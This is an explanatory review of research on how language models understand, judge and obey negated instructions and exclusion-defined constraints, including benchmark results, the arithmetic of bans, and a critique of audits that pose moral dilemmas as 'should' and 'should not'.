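# How language models handle negated instructions and constraints defined by exclusion

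## What a negated instruction asks for

Large language models are programs that continue text, and people steer most of them with written instructions. Many of these are negated instructions, which rule out a word, topic, object or action, called the forbidden item. Examples are "do not mention Paris", "never give medical advice" and "hand me any tool except the knife". An affirmative instruction specifies what to do or include. Affirmative and negated sentences differ in polarity.

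Negated instructions appear in everyday requests to chatbots, in the standing instructions that companies give their products, and in commands to robots. It is hard to determine whether models follow them as reliably as affirmative ones, because researchers have used "handling negation" to mean several different abilities, and because a ban can be harder or easier to follow than a demand for reasons unrelated to the word "not".

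### Understanding, judging and obeying

Comprehension means answering correctly when a question or statement contains a negation. For example, a model asked "Which of these cities is not in France: Lyon, Turin or Lille?" answers correctly if it picks Turin.

Judgement means agreeing or disagreeing with a claim about what someone ought to do. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, gave 16 models the story of a repairman who cannot afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and who has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. In one prompt the model had to agree or disagree that he should rob the store, and in another that he should not. Elkins and Chun stress that neither prompt orders the model to do what is described, and they leave open whether their results carry over to obedience.

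Compliance means producing output that follows an instruction. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) gives the example of asking for the capital of France while forbidding the word "Paris". The output complies with that ban if it does not contain the word.

A model can do well at one of these and badly at another. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) had seven models develop research proposals from briefs with fixed constraints, while a scripted user kept pressing for more novelty. After each of the first five turns, a separate query asked the model to restate the constraints. The final restatements were 97.3% accurate, yet many proposals no longer met the brief. The share of runs that combined a correct restatement with a breach ranged from 7.9% to 93.4% across the seven models when one model was the judge, and from 42.1% to 98.7%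 when another was. The brief stayed in view throughout, so a model could restate it without fully understanding it. Models also broke outright prohibitions less than any other type of constraint, at 2.5%, compared with 19.8% for limits on resources. The gap between restating constraints and following them therefore applies to constraints in general, and Kruthof's data give no reason to think it is widest for bans.

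Rana argues for the same gap in bans on single words, but from more indirect evidence. In about 40% of the cases where the model broke the ban, the instruction had still lowered the probability of the forbidden word by more than 0.1. Rana reads this partial effect as a sign of comprehension. That inference is based on one model with 7 billion parameters, which was never asked what the ban meant.

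A model can also give a verdict that doesn't match its understanding. Elkins and Chun had people code 198 of their models' responses, and 26 (13%) gave reasons that contradicted the stated decision. An example would be a response that disagrees with "he should not rob the store" and then argues coherently against robbery.

A model can comply with a negated instruction without understanding it. Almost any model told not to use the word "Paris" in a recipe for rye bread will comply, even if it ignores the instruction, because the word is unlikely to appear in such a recipe anyway.

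### What "not X" leaves open

An exclusion-defined constraint specifies what is allowed only by naming what is ruled out. *Tell Robot What Not to Do* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Place any food except the chips on the plate". Unlike "Put the hamburger on the plate", this instruction names only the food to leave alone. Everything else in the domain is the complement. If the table holds a hamburger, fries and chips, the complement of the chips is the hamburger and the fries. In symbols, for a domain D and an excluded set X, the complement is D \ X, the members of D that are not in X.

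The answers a negated instruction allows depend on the domain as much as on the exclusion, and speakers usually leave the domain unstated. "Name any animal except mammals" allows herons, trout and beetles, but not chairs, even though chairs aren't mammals either. The set of allowed answers is sometimes short enough to list, but if the instruction excludes only answers that mention Paris, the set contains every possible answer without that word, which is too many to list.

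A ban therefore leaves open a choice that an affirmative instruction may already settle. A model can obey a bare ban by doing nothing. Because a ban usually comes with a task in practice, Li and colleagues count a robot's attempt as a success only if it completes the task and respects the exclusion, so a robot that avoids the chips by never moving fails.

A model can be good at a task and still fail to choose what to do when an instruction only rules something out. Li and colleagues tested robot models that turn camera images and a written command into movements. One of them, trained only on affirmative instructions, succeeded in 92.8% of simulated trials with affirmative commands and in 2.6% with negated versions. To fix this, they trained further on negated instructions paired with affirmative ones that satisfy them. For example, they paired "any food except the chips" with the commands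 for the hamburger and for the fries. This amounts to listing the allowed options by hand, which is possible for three foods on a table but much less so for an open-ended category.

### Why fair comparison is hard

To test whether negation itself makes an instruction harder to follow, a researcher needs a matched pair of prompts, one worded affirmatively and one with a negation. The prompts match if exactly the same outputs satisfy both. "Write fewer than 100 words" and "do not write 100 words or more" match, because every text has either fewer than 100 words or at least 100. "Write in prose" and "do not use bullet points" do not match, because a table satisfies the second instruction but not the first. If models comply with these two at different rates, the reason may be that the second allows more outputs, not that it contains a negation.

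Rewording a negated instruction often changes what it asks for. Rana suggests replacing "Do not say Paris" with "Do not mention any cities" or "Use only general geographic terms". The first also forbids Lyon, and the second would steer the model to a different kind of answer. If the model then said "Paris" less often, the cause could be either the wider ban or the absence of "Paris" from the prompt. Rana leaves the comparison to future work.

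Other experiments compare a ban with no ban. The neutral prompts in *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) omit the negated instruction. This design is well suited to measuring how a ban changes the probability of the forbidden item, but it doesn't test whether an affirmative wording would have worked better.

In tests of judgement, the obvious pair of statements, "They should do X" and "They should not do X", has a logical flaw, because both are false when X is permitted but not required. Logicians call such statements contraries, as distinct from contradictories, of which exactly one is true. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026) counts disagreement with "should not" as endorsement of the action, the same as agreement with "should". Elkins and Chun use the same count but treat it as an upper limit, since rejecting a prohibition is not the same as recommending the action. The flaw probably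 had little effect in their data, where human coders found only one response in 198 that called the action permissible but not required.

Even logical equivalence leaves differences of wording. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, asked models for answers of an exact length and applied one automatic checker to every version of the request. They also tried affirmative rewordings that changed only the length of the instruction or the place of the number. Across nine models, compliance was:

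- 54.9% for "Answer using exactly N words";
- 48.2% for "Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words";
- 36.7% for "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N";
- 33.8% for "Avoid using any number of words other than N".

The last wording scores 21 points lower than the first, but the third wording, which contains no negation, already scores 18 points lower. Someone who tested only the first and last wordings might blame the whole drop on negation. Negated sentences tend to be longer than affirmative ones and to put the target later, so a matched pair needs affirmative controls for length and target position before the remaining drop can be attributed to negation.

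### The arithmetic of bans

A ban and a demand also differ in how many chances a model has to go wrong. Suppose a text offers n opportunities for the forbidden item to appear, and at each one the item slips in with probability p, independently of the others. The model avoids the item at one opportunity with probability 1 − p and at all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. It breaks the ban with probability

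1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 1% and n = 100, the probability of breaking the ban at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, even though the model is 99% reliable at each step.

If the instruction instead requires the item to appear at least once, any appearance that would have broken the ban now satisfies the instruction, so a model with the same p and n complies 63% of the time.

| Probability of the item at each opportunity | Opportunities | Item appears: ban broken, demand met | Item absent: ban kept, demand missed |
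|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 9.6% | 90.4% |
| 1% | 100 | 63.4% | 36.6% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% | 90.5% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 63.2% | 36.8% |

Compliance rates for bans and demands mean little without a measurement of how often the item appears when there is no instruction. Suppose a model ignores instructions and has a p = 1% chance of mentioning an item at each of n = 100 independent opportunities. It would score 63% on "mention the item" and 37% on "do not mention the item", and a careless reader would conclude that it has trouble with negation. At p = 0.1%, the same model would score about 10% on the demand and 90% on the ban, and would seem especially good at following prohibitions.

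A ban also requires much tighter control than a demand. To keep a ban in 95% of texts with 100 opportunities each, a model must hold p, the probability that the item appears at any one opportunity, to about 0.05%, or one slip in roughly 1,950 opportunities. To meet the demand in 95% of texts, it only needs to raise p to about 3%.

Treating each opportunity as independent is a simplification, because a word that has appeared once tends to come back, and the word is much more likely in some texts than in others. At the same average p, this clustering lowers the chance that a given text contains any slip. If half of all texts have p = 2% and the other half have p = 0, the average is still 1%, but only 43% of texts break the ban, against 63% under the formula. Rana's measurements show how uneven p can be. Each answer was one word long and so offered a single opportunity. The model broke the ban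 in 5% of samples where it had been unlikely to say the word in the first place, and in 44% where the word was the answer it strongly favoured. Sixteen samples drawn from one prompt also resemble each other, so Rana calculated the margins of error by resampling whole prompts.

### Where the slip probability comes from

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, called the next-token probability. The system picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The same word can be written with different tokens, so to measure how likely a model was to answer "Paris", Rana added up the probabilities of the word in different capitalisations, with and without a leading space, and excluded continuations such as "Parisian".

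The model first computes a raw score for each token, called its logit. To turn logits into probabilities, it raises e (about 2.72) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum over all tokens. Lowering one token's logit by 2, with the others unchanged, divides its odds by e², about 7.4. A token at 20% falls to about 3%, but one at 94% falls only to about 68%. The same reduction can therefore be enough to suppress a forbidden word that was already unlikely but too small to suppress one that was the obvious answer.

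A language model turns its input into logits through a stack of layers, 28 in the model that Rana studied. Each position in the text has a long list of numbers, and every layer adds something to those numbers. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions. Where the answer begins, a head can draw on the words "do not", the forbidden word itself or the question. The rest of the layer is a feed-forward block, which transforms the numbers at each position separately. The heads and the feed-forward block can each raise or lower the logit of a given token.

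A pretrained model only continues text. Instruction tuning trains it on pairs of instructions and suitable outputs, so that it responds to a request instead of extending it. Suzuki, Sakai and colleagues (2025), in *Superfluous Instruction*, point out that FLAN, a widely used collection of instruction templates, contains only positive instructions. A model that mishandles "does not contain the keyword" may have a general weakness with negation, or may have seen too few such instructions in training. They argue that earlier tests could not distinguish between these explanations.

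Many recent models also write out intermediate reasoning steps before answering, and the final answer depends partly on those steps. A model can use them to check a draft against a ban. The reasoning can affect the answer only if it comes first. In Elkins and Chun's response format, the agree-or-disagree decision came before the explanation, so the explanation could not influence the decision.

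## Tests of whether models understand "not"

A direct test of comprehension is to add "not" to a sentence that a model completes correctly and check whether the completion changes. Kassner and Schütze ran this test in 2020 on BERT, a Google model that predicts a hidden word in a sentence. Rezaei and Blanco recount in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) that BERT completed both "A beagle is a type of" and "A beagle is not a type of" with "dog".

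Kassner and Schütze built a larger set of such items, LAMA-Neg, by inserting negations into the factual statements of an existing test called LAMA. A model errs when its top guess is still the original word. A model that ignored "not" would err on the negated statements as often as it is right on the originals. Rezaei and Blanco measured both rates. On statements drawn from SQuAD, a set of reading questions, the larger version of BERT was right on 15.7% of the originals and erred on 15.8% of the negated ones, which is what ignoring "not" would produce. On statements from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts, the two rates were 15.2% and 4.1%, so the negation changed most of the answers.

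Fill-in-the-blank tests like this one can reveal that a model misunderstands negation, but a low error rate doesn't prove that it understands. Rezaei and Blanco point out that a model could reach 0% by producing random words whenever it encounters a negation.

Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), in *Language models are not naysayers*, gave a similar test to models that write text from left to right. They listed wrong completions for each sentence and measured how much of the probability of a model's top k guesses fell on that list:

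error = Σ cᵢ · 1(wᵢ is on the list) / Σ cᵢ,

where cᵢ is the probability of the i-th guess wᵢ, and the indicator 1(…) equals 1 if the guess is on the list and 0 otherwise. Suppose the sentence is "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of" and the top two guesses are "drug" at 30% and "food" at 20%. The error is then 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. In the GPT-Neo family, which ranges from 125 million to 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the larger models made more errors, although the rates stayed below 0.15. Errors rose steeply when the prompt first stated the truth, as in "An expectorant is a type of medicine. An expectorant isn't a type of". Truong and colleagues conclude that the models were repeating the preceding text.

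### Whether larger models do worse

The idea that bigger models handle negation worse comes in large part from Jang, Ye and Seo's *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?* (2022). They took 300 items from each of nine tasks in commonsense reasoning, sentence completion and question answering, and wrote an original and a negated prompt for each task. For example, "Complete the sentence with an appropriate ending" became "Complete the sentence with an inappropriate ending". They tested OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's OPT, a family of open models, with up to 175 billion parameters. Larger models were more accurate on the original prompts but less accurate on the negated ones, a decline researchers call inverse scaling.

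The average of the two scores stayed near 50% at every model size because the models ignored the change from "appropriate" to "inappropriate". If a model picks the right option on a share a of the original prompts and picks the same options on the negated prompts, it scores 1 − a on the negated ones. The average is then (a + 1 − a)/2 = 50% for any a. A larger model that knows more answers has a higher a, and so a lower score on the negated prompts. The drop in that score as models grow therefore doesn't show that large models understood negation less well than small ones.

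Jang and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a task. When they trained small OPT models on negated prompts, accuracy rose on those prompts but fell on the original ones. The average again stayed around 50%, as it would if the models had learned to pick a wrong option whichever prompt they saw. Three 13-year-olds did far better when they answered 50 original and 50 negated prompts from each of three tasks. Jang and colleagues reported a 31.3% gap between them and the best method.

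Training on a broad mix of instructions helped more. Truong and colleagues compared GPT-3 with InstructGPT, its instruction-tuned successor, on inference tasks in which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. On one set with added negations, accuracy rose from 26.7% with GPT-3 to 64.0% with InstructGPT; guessing among the three options would give about 33%. On another set, it rose from 52.5% to 76.7%. Because OpenAI hadn't disclosed the training data, Truong and colleagues could not rule out that InstructGPT had been trained on similar tasks.

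Two results got worse, however. Errors on the fill-in-the-blank test rose slightly, from 0.172 to 0.195, and accuracy dropped from 54.0% to 47.0% on a set that tests how negation reverses an inference. "He owns a dog" implies "he owns an animal", but "he does not own a dog" doesn't imply "he does not own an animal". ChatGPT, the next model in the line, explained its wrong answer to such an item by applying the rule for affirmative sentences to the negated sentence.

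Other work from the same period suggested that inverse scaling might not always hold. In 2022 the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse, chose NeQA, a set of negated multiple-choice questions, as one of its first winners. Later that year, Wei, Tay and Le argued in *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* that accuracy on some such tasks falls with model size and then recovers in the largest models. Truong and colleagues cite that work as evidence that large instruction-tuned models reduce the decline. After a small trial with ChatGPT, they also warned that their own main findings might not hold for newer models.

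### Current models on negated questions

The largest recent test is *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026), which converts questions from six existing benchmarks into pairs that differ only in a negation. PopQA and RippleEdits test factual knowledge, PhantomWiki and SynthWorlds test reasoning from supplied documents, and GQA and PTR ask about images. Each question has up to four negated versions, which use "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". The full set has 105,048 examples, with 52,743 of them reserved for the final tests.

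They scored each model in three steps, and only the cases that passed one step went on to the next:

- Accuracy is the share of original questions that the model answers correctly.
- Answer change is the share of those correct answers that the model replaces with something different in meaning when the question contains a negation.
- Category preservation is the share of the changed answers that are still the right kind of thing, such as a city for a question about a capital.

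Suppose a model answers "Madrid" to "What is the capital of Spain?" For the negated question, the answer "Madrid" fails the second step, "a banana" fails the third, and "Paris" passes all three.

| Model | Original question answered correctly | Answer changed under negation | Changed answer in the right category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8% | 62.6% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 60.3% | 95.3% |
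| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.2% | 52.9% | 96.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 48.0% | 95.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9% | 47.4% | 96.8% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32.4% | 46.0% | 93.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6% | 39.1% | 94.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 28.9% | 87.2% |

When the models failed to handle a negation, they usually repeated their previous answer and rarely responded with nonsense. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna repeated itself in 52.0% of the cases it had first answered correctly, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 39.7%.

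These averages give each benchmark equal weight, although SynthWorlds supplies only 840 examples and PopQA supplies 37,426. SynthWorlds was the hardest benchmark for both commercial models, with answer-change rates of 31.6% for Luna and 34.9% for Sonnet. Leaving it out would raise their averages modestly, to about 51% for Luna and 65% for Sonnet, and Luna would still repeat its answer in nearly half of the cases.

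The scoring is also lenient because the third step ignores whether the new answer is factually correct. A reply can pass even if it is another true answer to the original question. For example, a model asked what a person's occupation is not could pass by naming a second occupation that the person does have. Yoon and colleagues excluded PhantomWiki questions with more than one right answer to prevent this.

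Inverse scaling does not appear in the one model family tested at several sizes. The answer-change rate of Gemma 3, Google's open model, rose from 39.1% at 4 billion parameters to 47.4% at 12 billion and 62.6% at 27 billion. The rate rose at each step on five of the six benchmarks but dipped at the middle size on PhantomWiki. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because each model's rate covers only the questions it first answered correctly, and the larger models answered more questions correctly.

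### Why confident answers come back

Yoon and colleagues found that, averaged over the six open models, the more confident a model was in its original answer, the more often it repeated that answer when the prompt was negated. They measured confidence by the average log-probability the model gave to the answer's tokens. The strength and shape of the link varied from model to model.

We would expect this pattern if negation lowered the original answer's logit by a similar amount each time, regardless of its lead over other answers. The question tests alone can't show that models work this way, but Yoon and colleagues' study of model internals suggests that they do.

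Models also tend to fall back on a default answer to negated questions of a given type, such as "Paris" for capitals. This helps when the answer to avoid is Madrid but hurts when it is Paris. Yoon and colleagues found that, in 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark, the answer changed less often when the original answer was the model's default than when it wasn't. For Gemma 3 12B, it changed in 34.2% of cases where the original answer was the default and 53.2% of the others.

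### Whether the questions are too odd

People rarely have a reason to ask "What is not the capital of Spain?", because almost any city would be a correct answer and the reply would tell them very little. A cooperative reader may assume the "not" is a mistake and answer "Madrid". If models also do this, then when they answer "Madrid" both with and without the "not", they have detected the negation but treated it as a mistake.

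Yoon and colleagues' validation doesn't address this objection. They had GPT-5.6 Luna check whether each negated question was grammatical, had one clear interpretation and negated the whole of the original proposition. Luna rejected 21,708 of 126,756 candidates (17.1%). Most failed the third criterion, and 84% of those failures involved "never", which can turn a question about a fact into one about time. But they instructed Luna to judge "grammaticality, not naturalness or pragmatic plausibility", so a question could pass even if it would sound very strange in conversation.

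Three authors also labelled a sample of 240 questions by the same criteria. They agreed unanimously on nearly all of them for grammar and clarity, and on 77.1% for the scope of the negation. These labels show that people can parse the questions, but without data on how people would answer them, we can't tell how much repetition is normal for a cooperative reader.

The scoring of the answers is better supported. Luna was also the judge for this step, even though it was one of the models under test. On a second sample of 240 examples, its verdicts matched the majority of three human labellers in 96.1% of decisions. Those answers came from Gemma 3 12B, so the check can't rule out a bias towards Luna's own answers, but a large bias is unlikely because Luna's score was middling.

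Some of the results bear indirectly on the objection. The link with confidence fits either account, since a reader who is certain that Madrid is the capital may also be more likely to treat "not" as a mistake. The effect of favourite answers is harder to explain as politeness, because a model's habit of saying "Paris" has no bearing on whether the asker made a mistake. But this effect is not decisive, since models may also be most confident about their favourite answers.

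RippleEdits offers another clue because its items are unfinished sentences rather than questions. A model that completes "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not" with "association football player" has produced a false statement, which is hard to explain as an attempt to be cooperative. All eight models changed their answers less often on RippleEdits than on PopQA, the other factual benchmark. One would expect the opposite if models repeated their answers mainly out of courtesy to a confused asker. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because the two benchmarks cover different facts.

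Some of the repeated answers probably reflect a charitable reading, in which the "not" is taken as a slip, but the data don't show how many. The rates are safest to read as a measure of how often an inserted "not" changes a model's answer, since they may understate how well models understand negation. According to Truong and colleagues, Gubelmann and Handschuh argued in 2022 that earlier tests had underestimated language models' grasp of negation and that the problem lay more in the context of the tasks. "Which of these cities is not the capital of Spain?" would be a poor quiz question even if only one city on the list were not a capital, because several options could be right. "Which of these cities is not in Spain?", with one foreign city on the list, is better because the negation has a purpose and the reader has little reason to suspect a slip.

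### "Not correct" and "incorrect"

How a question expresses negation can matter as much as whether it contains negation. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) gave 29 models yes-or-no questions about sentences with words like "probably" and "must". In one, the model is told that Savir must be at a party and asked whether it follows that he will probably be there. In the negated versions, the right answer is reversed.

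Hasan and colleagues compared questions negated with a prefix, such as "Is it incorrect that…?", with questions negated with "not", such as "Is it not correct that…?". Average accuracy was 52.3% with the prefix and 33.6% with "not", and 25 of the 29 models did better with the prefix.

Guessing doesn't explain accuracy far below 50% on yes-or-no questions. English speakers often use "Is it not correct that…?" to invite agreement, and then "yes" means that the statement is correct. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity, which could explain Claude Sonnet 4.6's results. Its accuracy fell from 78.5% with the prefix to 17.5% with "not", while its share of "yes" answers rose from 23.5% to 84.5%. Reading the questions as invitations to agree reverses every correct answer. If Sonnet answered yes or no each time, the same replies would score 82.5% under that reading, slightly better than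 its score with the prefix. Sonnet may therefore have understood the questions but interpreted them in a different sense from the one used for scoring.

The ambiguity doesn't explain every result. "Is it not probable that…?" can also invite agreement, but models averaged 56.5% accuracy on it, close to their 58.4% on "Is it false that…?". On "Does it not follow that…?", they averaged 29.2%. Hasan and colleagues conclude that the difficulty depends on where "not" appears in the question, and they found that larger models did little better on the "follow" wording.

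Many models leaned heavily towards "yes" or towards "no" whatever the question, so much of their weakness in this test has nothing to do with negation. To expose this bias, Hasan and colleagues scored each model on whichever was lower, its accuracy on questions whose right answer was "yes" or its accuracy on those whose right answer was "no". Only nine of the 29 models beat the 50% expected from random guessing, and only ten did when scored on affirmative questions alone. Hasan and colleagues also turned off written reasoning where a model allowed it, or set it low, so their results apply to quick answers.

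The contrast between prefixes and "not" also changes how to interpret Jang and colleagues' older results. Their negated prompts all used "incorrect", "inappropriate" or "unnatural", and none used "not". Jang and colleagues therefore tested whether models respond to negative adjectives, which most of Hasan and colleagues' models handle better than "not".

### Paraphrases, prompts and training

One way to help models with negation is to restate the text without it. For example, "The screen didn't display any images" can become "The screen stayed blank". Rezaei and Blanco generated such paraphrases, called affirmative interpretations, automatically and added them to a model's input. They tested the method on CondaQA, which has 14,182 question-and-answer pairs about passages with negations. Human writers made three edited versions of each passage, one that paraphrases the negation, one that changes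 what it applies to and one that removes it. A model passes the strictest measure, group consistency, only if it answers a question correctly for the original passage and all three edits.

RoBERTa-large, a refinement of BERT, reached 29.6% on that measure without the paraphrases and 31.4% with them, a small gain. Paraphrasing suits some sentences better than others. A screen without images can be called "blank", but "a city that is not the capital of Spain" has no similar positive description, because the permitted cities share only that they aren't Madrid.

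Rezaei and Blanco got better results from extra training. They took pairs of consecutive sentences from Wikipedia and reversed the polarity of the second by adding or removing a negation. The model had to tell the true continuation from the altered one. After "The computer screen stayed blank", for example, "It didn't display any images" makes sense and "It displayed some images" does not. In a second exercise, the model was given only the first sentence and predicted whether the next would contain a negation. With both exercises, RoBERTa-large's group consistency rose to 34.8%. The smaller RoBERTa-base went from 2.4% to 17.6% with the first exercise alone. Accuracy on ordinary inference tasks changed little for most models, so the gains came without the loss that Jang and colleagues had observed. But Rezaei and Blanco trained only BERT and RoBERTa, which are very small by current standards,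 and it isn't known whether large chat models would benefit as much.

Adding a warning to the prompt takes less work, but its effects are less predictable. Truong and colleagues told InstructGPT that a task required reasoning about negation. Its accuracy at telling synonyms from antonyms rose from 68.7% to 78.0%, but its accuracy on the dog-and-animal inferences fell from 47.0% to 40.0%. *This is not a Disimprovement* (Barreto and Jana, 2025) tested prompts that warn about negation and prompts that assign the model a persona. Overall accuracy improved by at most 3.17%, although accuracy on one class of items, called distractor negation, rose by up to 25.14%. Reordering a prompt without changing its meaning also made the results unstable. Within a model family, accuracy was more closely related to a model's attention to negation words than to its size.

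Training a current model directly on negated questions can teach it a shortcut instead of a general skill. Yoon and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on negated PopQA questions in the standard way, and the answer-change rate on PopQA rose from 58.1% to 96.8%. But the model now relied on a small set of replies. When the answer to avoid was the model's most common reply, the change rate fell from 34.2% to 18.8%. An alternative method, which requires a larger correction when the model is more confident in its original answer, raised the rate in those cases to 40.2%.

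## Audits that put the same proposal as "should" and "should not"

A model can contradict itself even on a moral dilemma that may have no right answer, for example by disagreeing that a man should rob a store and also disagreeing that he should not. Elkins and Chun looked for such contradictions in two 2026 audits, one of 16 models and the other, reported in *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, of 23. Both used the same 14 dilemmas and many of the same models, so the larger audit is not an independent check on the smaller one.

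### Four wordings and a forced answer

The dilemmas cover medicine, finance, business, law, war, education and science, with two in each. In one, a doctor has a single dose of a life-saving drug and two patients who need it: a young father in prison and the doctor's elderly uncle. In another, a soldier has orders to fire on a building that probably shelters terrorists and probably civilians too.

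A program turned each dilemma into four proposals. For the repairman who cannot afford his daughter's surgery, they were:

- "They should rob the store to pay for the surgery."
- "They should not rob the store to pay for the surgery."
- "They should save their daughter even if it means they must rob the store."
- "They should not save their daughter if it means they must rob the store."

The model read the story and one proposal, then had to answer "agree" or "disagree", with no option for "it depends". Each model answered each proposal 30 times, which comes to 26,880 requests for 16 models. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* reports 39,975 valid decisions for its 23 models, but 23 models could supply at most 38,640. The reported total must include answers from three models that Elkins and Chun excluded for giving too many malformed replies.

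To compare the wordings, Elkins and Chun convert every answer into a verdict on the action itself, so disagreeing that the man should not rob the store counts as endorsing the robbery. If d is 1 for "agree" and 0 for "disagree", the converted answer is d for an affirmative proposal and 1 − d for a negated one. Averaging the converted answers gives an endorsement rate for each wording, and the index is

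highest endorsement rate − lowest endorsement rate.

Elkins and Chun call this the Negation Sensitivity Index in the 16-model audit and the Syntactic Variation Index in the 23-model audit, but the formula is the same. It ranges from 0, when the endorsement rate is equal under all wordings, to 1, when the rate is 0% under one wording and 100% under another.

The two longer wordings change more than polarity, because they also mention the daughter and add a condition. Someone could reject "They should not save their daughter if it means they must rob the store" because it sounds heartless, without favouring robbery. In the revised version of the 16-model audit, Elkins and Chun no longer attribute the effects of these wordings to negation alone, but the scores they publish for each model still use all four wordings. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* attributes its average index entirely to the difference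 between "should" and "should not", but the index is a range over four wordings, so it cannot support that claim.

### Undoing the conversion

In the 16-model audit, four small open models with 1 to 4 billion parameters endorsed the action 24% of the time when the proposal was worded with "should" and 77% of the time when it was worded with "should not".

In the raw answers, the models agreed with the "should" version of a proposal 24% of the time and with the "should not" version 23% of the time, so on average the word "not" barely changed their answers. The 77% endorsement rate under "should not" comes from counting disagreement with that version as endorsement of the proposed action.

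| Audit | Group | Agreed with "should" | Agreed with "should not" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 models | Small open | 24% | 23% | 47% |
| 16 models | US commercial | 25% | 66% | 91% |
| 16 models | Chinese | 37% | 79% | 116% |
| 23 models | Small open | 29% | 20% | 49% |
| 23 models | US commercial | 25% | 60% | 85% |
| 23 models | Chinese | 31% | 73% | 104% |

If a model's answers always either support or oppose the action, its rates of agreement with the "should" and "should not" versions add up to 100%. The small open models' totals fell far short of 100% in both audits.

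But the similar averages, 24% agreement with "should" and 23% with "should not", combine dilemmas in which the models behaved very differently. The models agreed that the repairman should rob the store in 52% of answers and never agreed that he should not. They always agreed that the soldier should fire and never that he should not. Elkins and Chun interpret the soldier result as ignoring the negation, but a model that ignored it would have agreed with both proposals, whereas a consistent model would agree with one and reject the other, as these did. If all 14 dilemmas count equally, agreement in the remaining 12 averages about 15% for "should" and 27% for "should not". The small models did respond to "not", though the direction and size of the response varied.

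### What the index can distinguish

Let p₀ be the rate of agreement with "should" and p₁ the rate of agreement with "should not". The converted endorsement rates are p₀ and 1 − p₁, so the index for these two wordings is |p₀ + p₁ − 1|. Very different habits can produce the same score:

| Behaviour | p₀ | p₁ | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always favours the action | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Always opposes the action | 0% | 100% | 0 |
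| Disagrees with every proposal | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| Agrees with every proposal | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Ignores "not" and agrees 24% of the time | 24% | 24% | 0.52 |
| Ignores "not" and agrees half the time | 50% | 50% | 0 |

A model can understand "not" perfectly and still get the worst possible score if it disagrees with everything, while answering at random earns the best score. This matters because *Syntactic Framing Fragility* recommends a score below 0.2 for systems that make decisions on their own. Elkins and Chun propose a similar range in the 16-model audit but describe it as illustrative.

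Chance also inflates the index, since the highest of several measured rates will exceed the lowest even if the true rates are equal. With four wordings, 30 answers per wording and a true rate of 50%, a perfectly stable model would score about 0.19 on average. The revised paper corrects for this by subtracting the score expected from chance. The correction is at most about 0.05 for 15 of the 16 models, largely because they tended to repeat the same answer, and all 16 still scored higher than chance would explain.

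The revision also adds a signed measure, p₀ + p₁ − 1, which is negative when models disagree too much and positive when they agree too much. The value is −0.54 for the small open models, −0.08 for the US models and +0.16 for the Chinese ones. Elkins and Chun take the −0.54 as evidence of blindness to negation, but a habit of disagreeing would also produce a negative value. The negative value is evidence against flattery as an explanation, because a model that flattered the user by accepting each proposal would score above zero.

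Disagreeing with both proposals can be coherent. A model that withholds judgement may disagree with whichever proposal it sees, and human coders labelled 12 of 198 responses as uncertain and 11 as refusals or invalid. They found almost no responses that called the action permissible but not required.

The Chinese models' endorsement rate in the 16-model paper fell from 37% under "should" to 21% under "should not". Because the conversion already accounts for the "not", a consistent model's rate would have stayed at 37%. In raw terms, consistent models would have agreed with "should not" 63% of the time, but these models agreed 79% of the time. In the paper's first version, Elkins and Chun described the drop as a move in the correct direction, which would be right if "should not" were an order to think less well of the action. The revised paper counts the 16-point drop as sensitivity to framing.

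### What human coding changed

To find out whether converted answers reflect what a response actually argues, two trained coders labelled the stance of 198 responses from the 16-model audit. The conversion had counted 102 of them as endorsements. The coders rejected 39 of those (38.2%):

- 25 opposed the action;
- 8 were uncertain or said that it depended;
- 5 were refusals or invalid;
- 1 called the action permissible but not required.

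The errors were concentrated in the wordings that had produced the most striking figures. Under the longer negated wording, where the small open models had appeared to endorse the action 100% of the time, 26 of 57 apparent endorsements were false, compared with none of 9 under plain "should".

The revised abstract still gives the 24% and 100% figures, but it adds that binary answers exaggerate the instability and that human coding confirms it is genuine. The coding supports the first claim better than the second. After weighting to reflect the full set, the coders' labels imply that 34% of responses across all the models endorsed the action under "should" and 26% under "should not". In the converted answers, endorsement instead rose from about 28% to 42%, with each model counted equally. The eight-point fall is a rough estimate because only about a quarter of the coded responses came from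 affirmative wordings, but it gives little support to the idea that "not" makes models favour the action.

The gap between groups also shrinks. Under the negated wordings, the coders found genuine endorsement in 32% to 36% of responses from each of the three groups. The small open models gave reasoning that conflicted with their stated decision in 32% of their coded responses, compared with 4.5% for US models and 3.0% for Chinese ones. The prompt asked for the decision before the reasoning, so these models may have chosen the wrong label for a view they then explained correctly.

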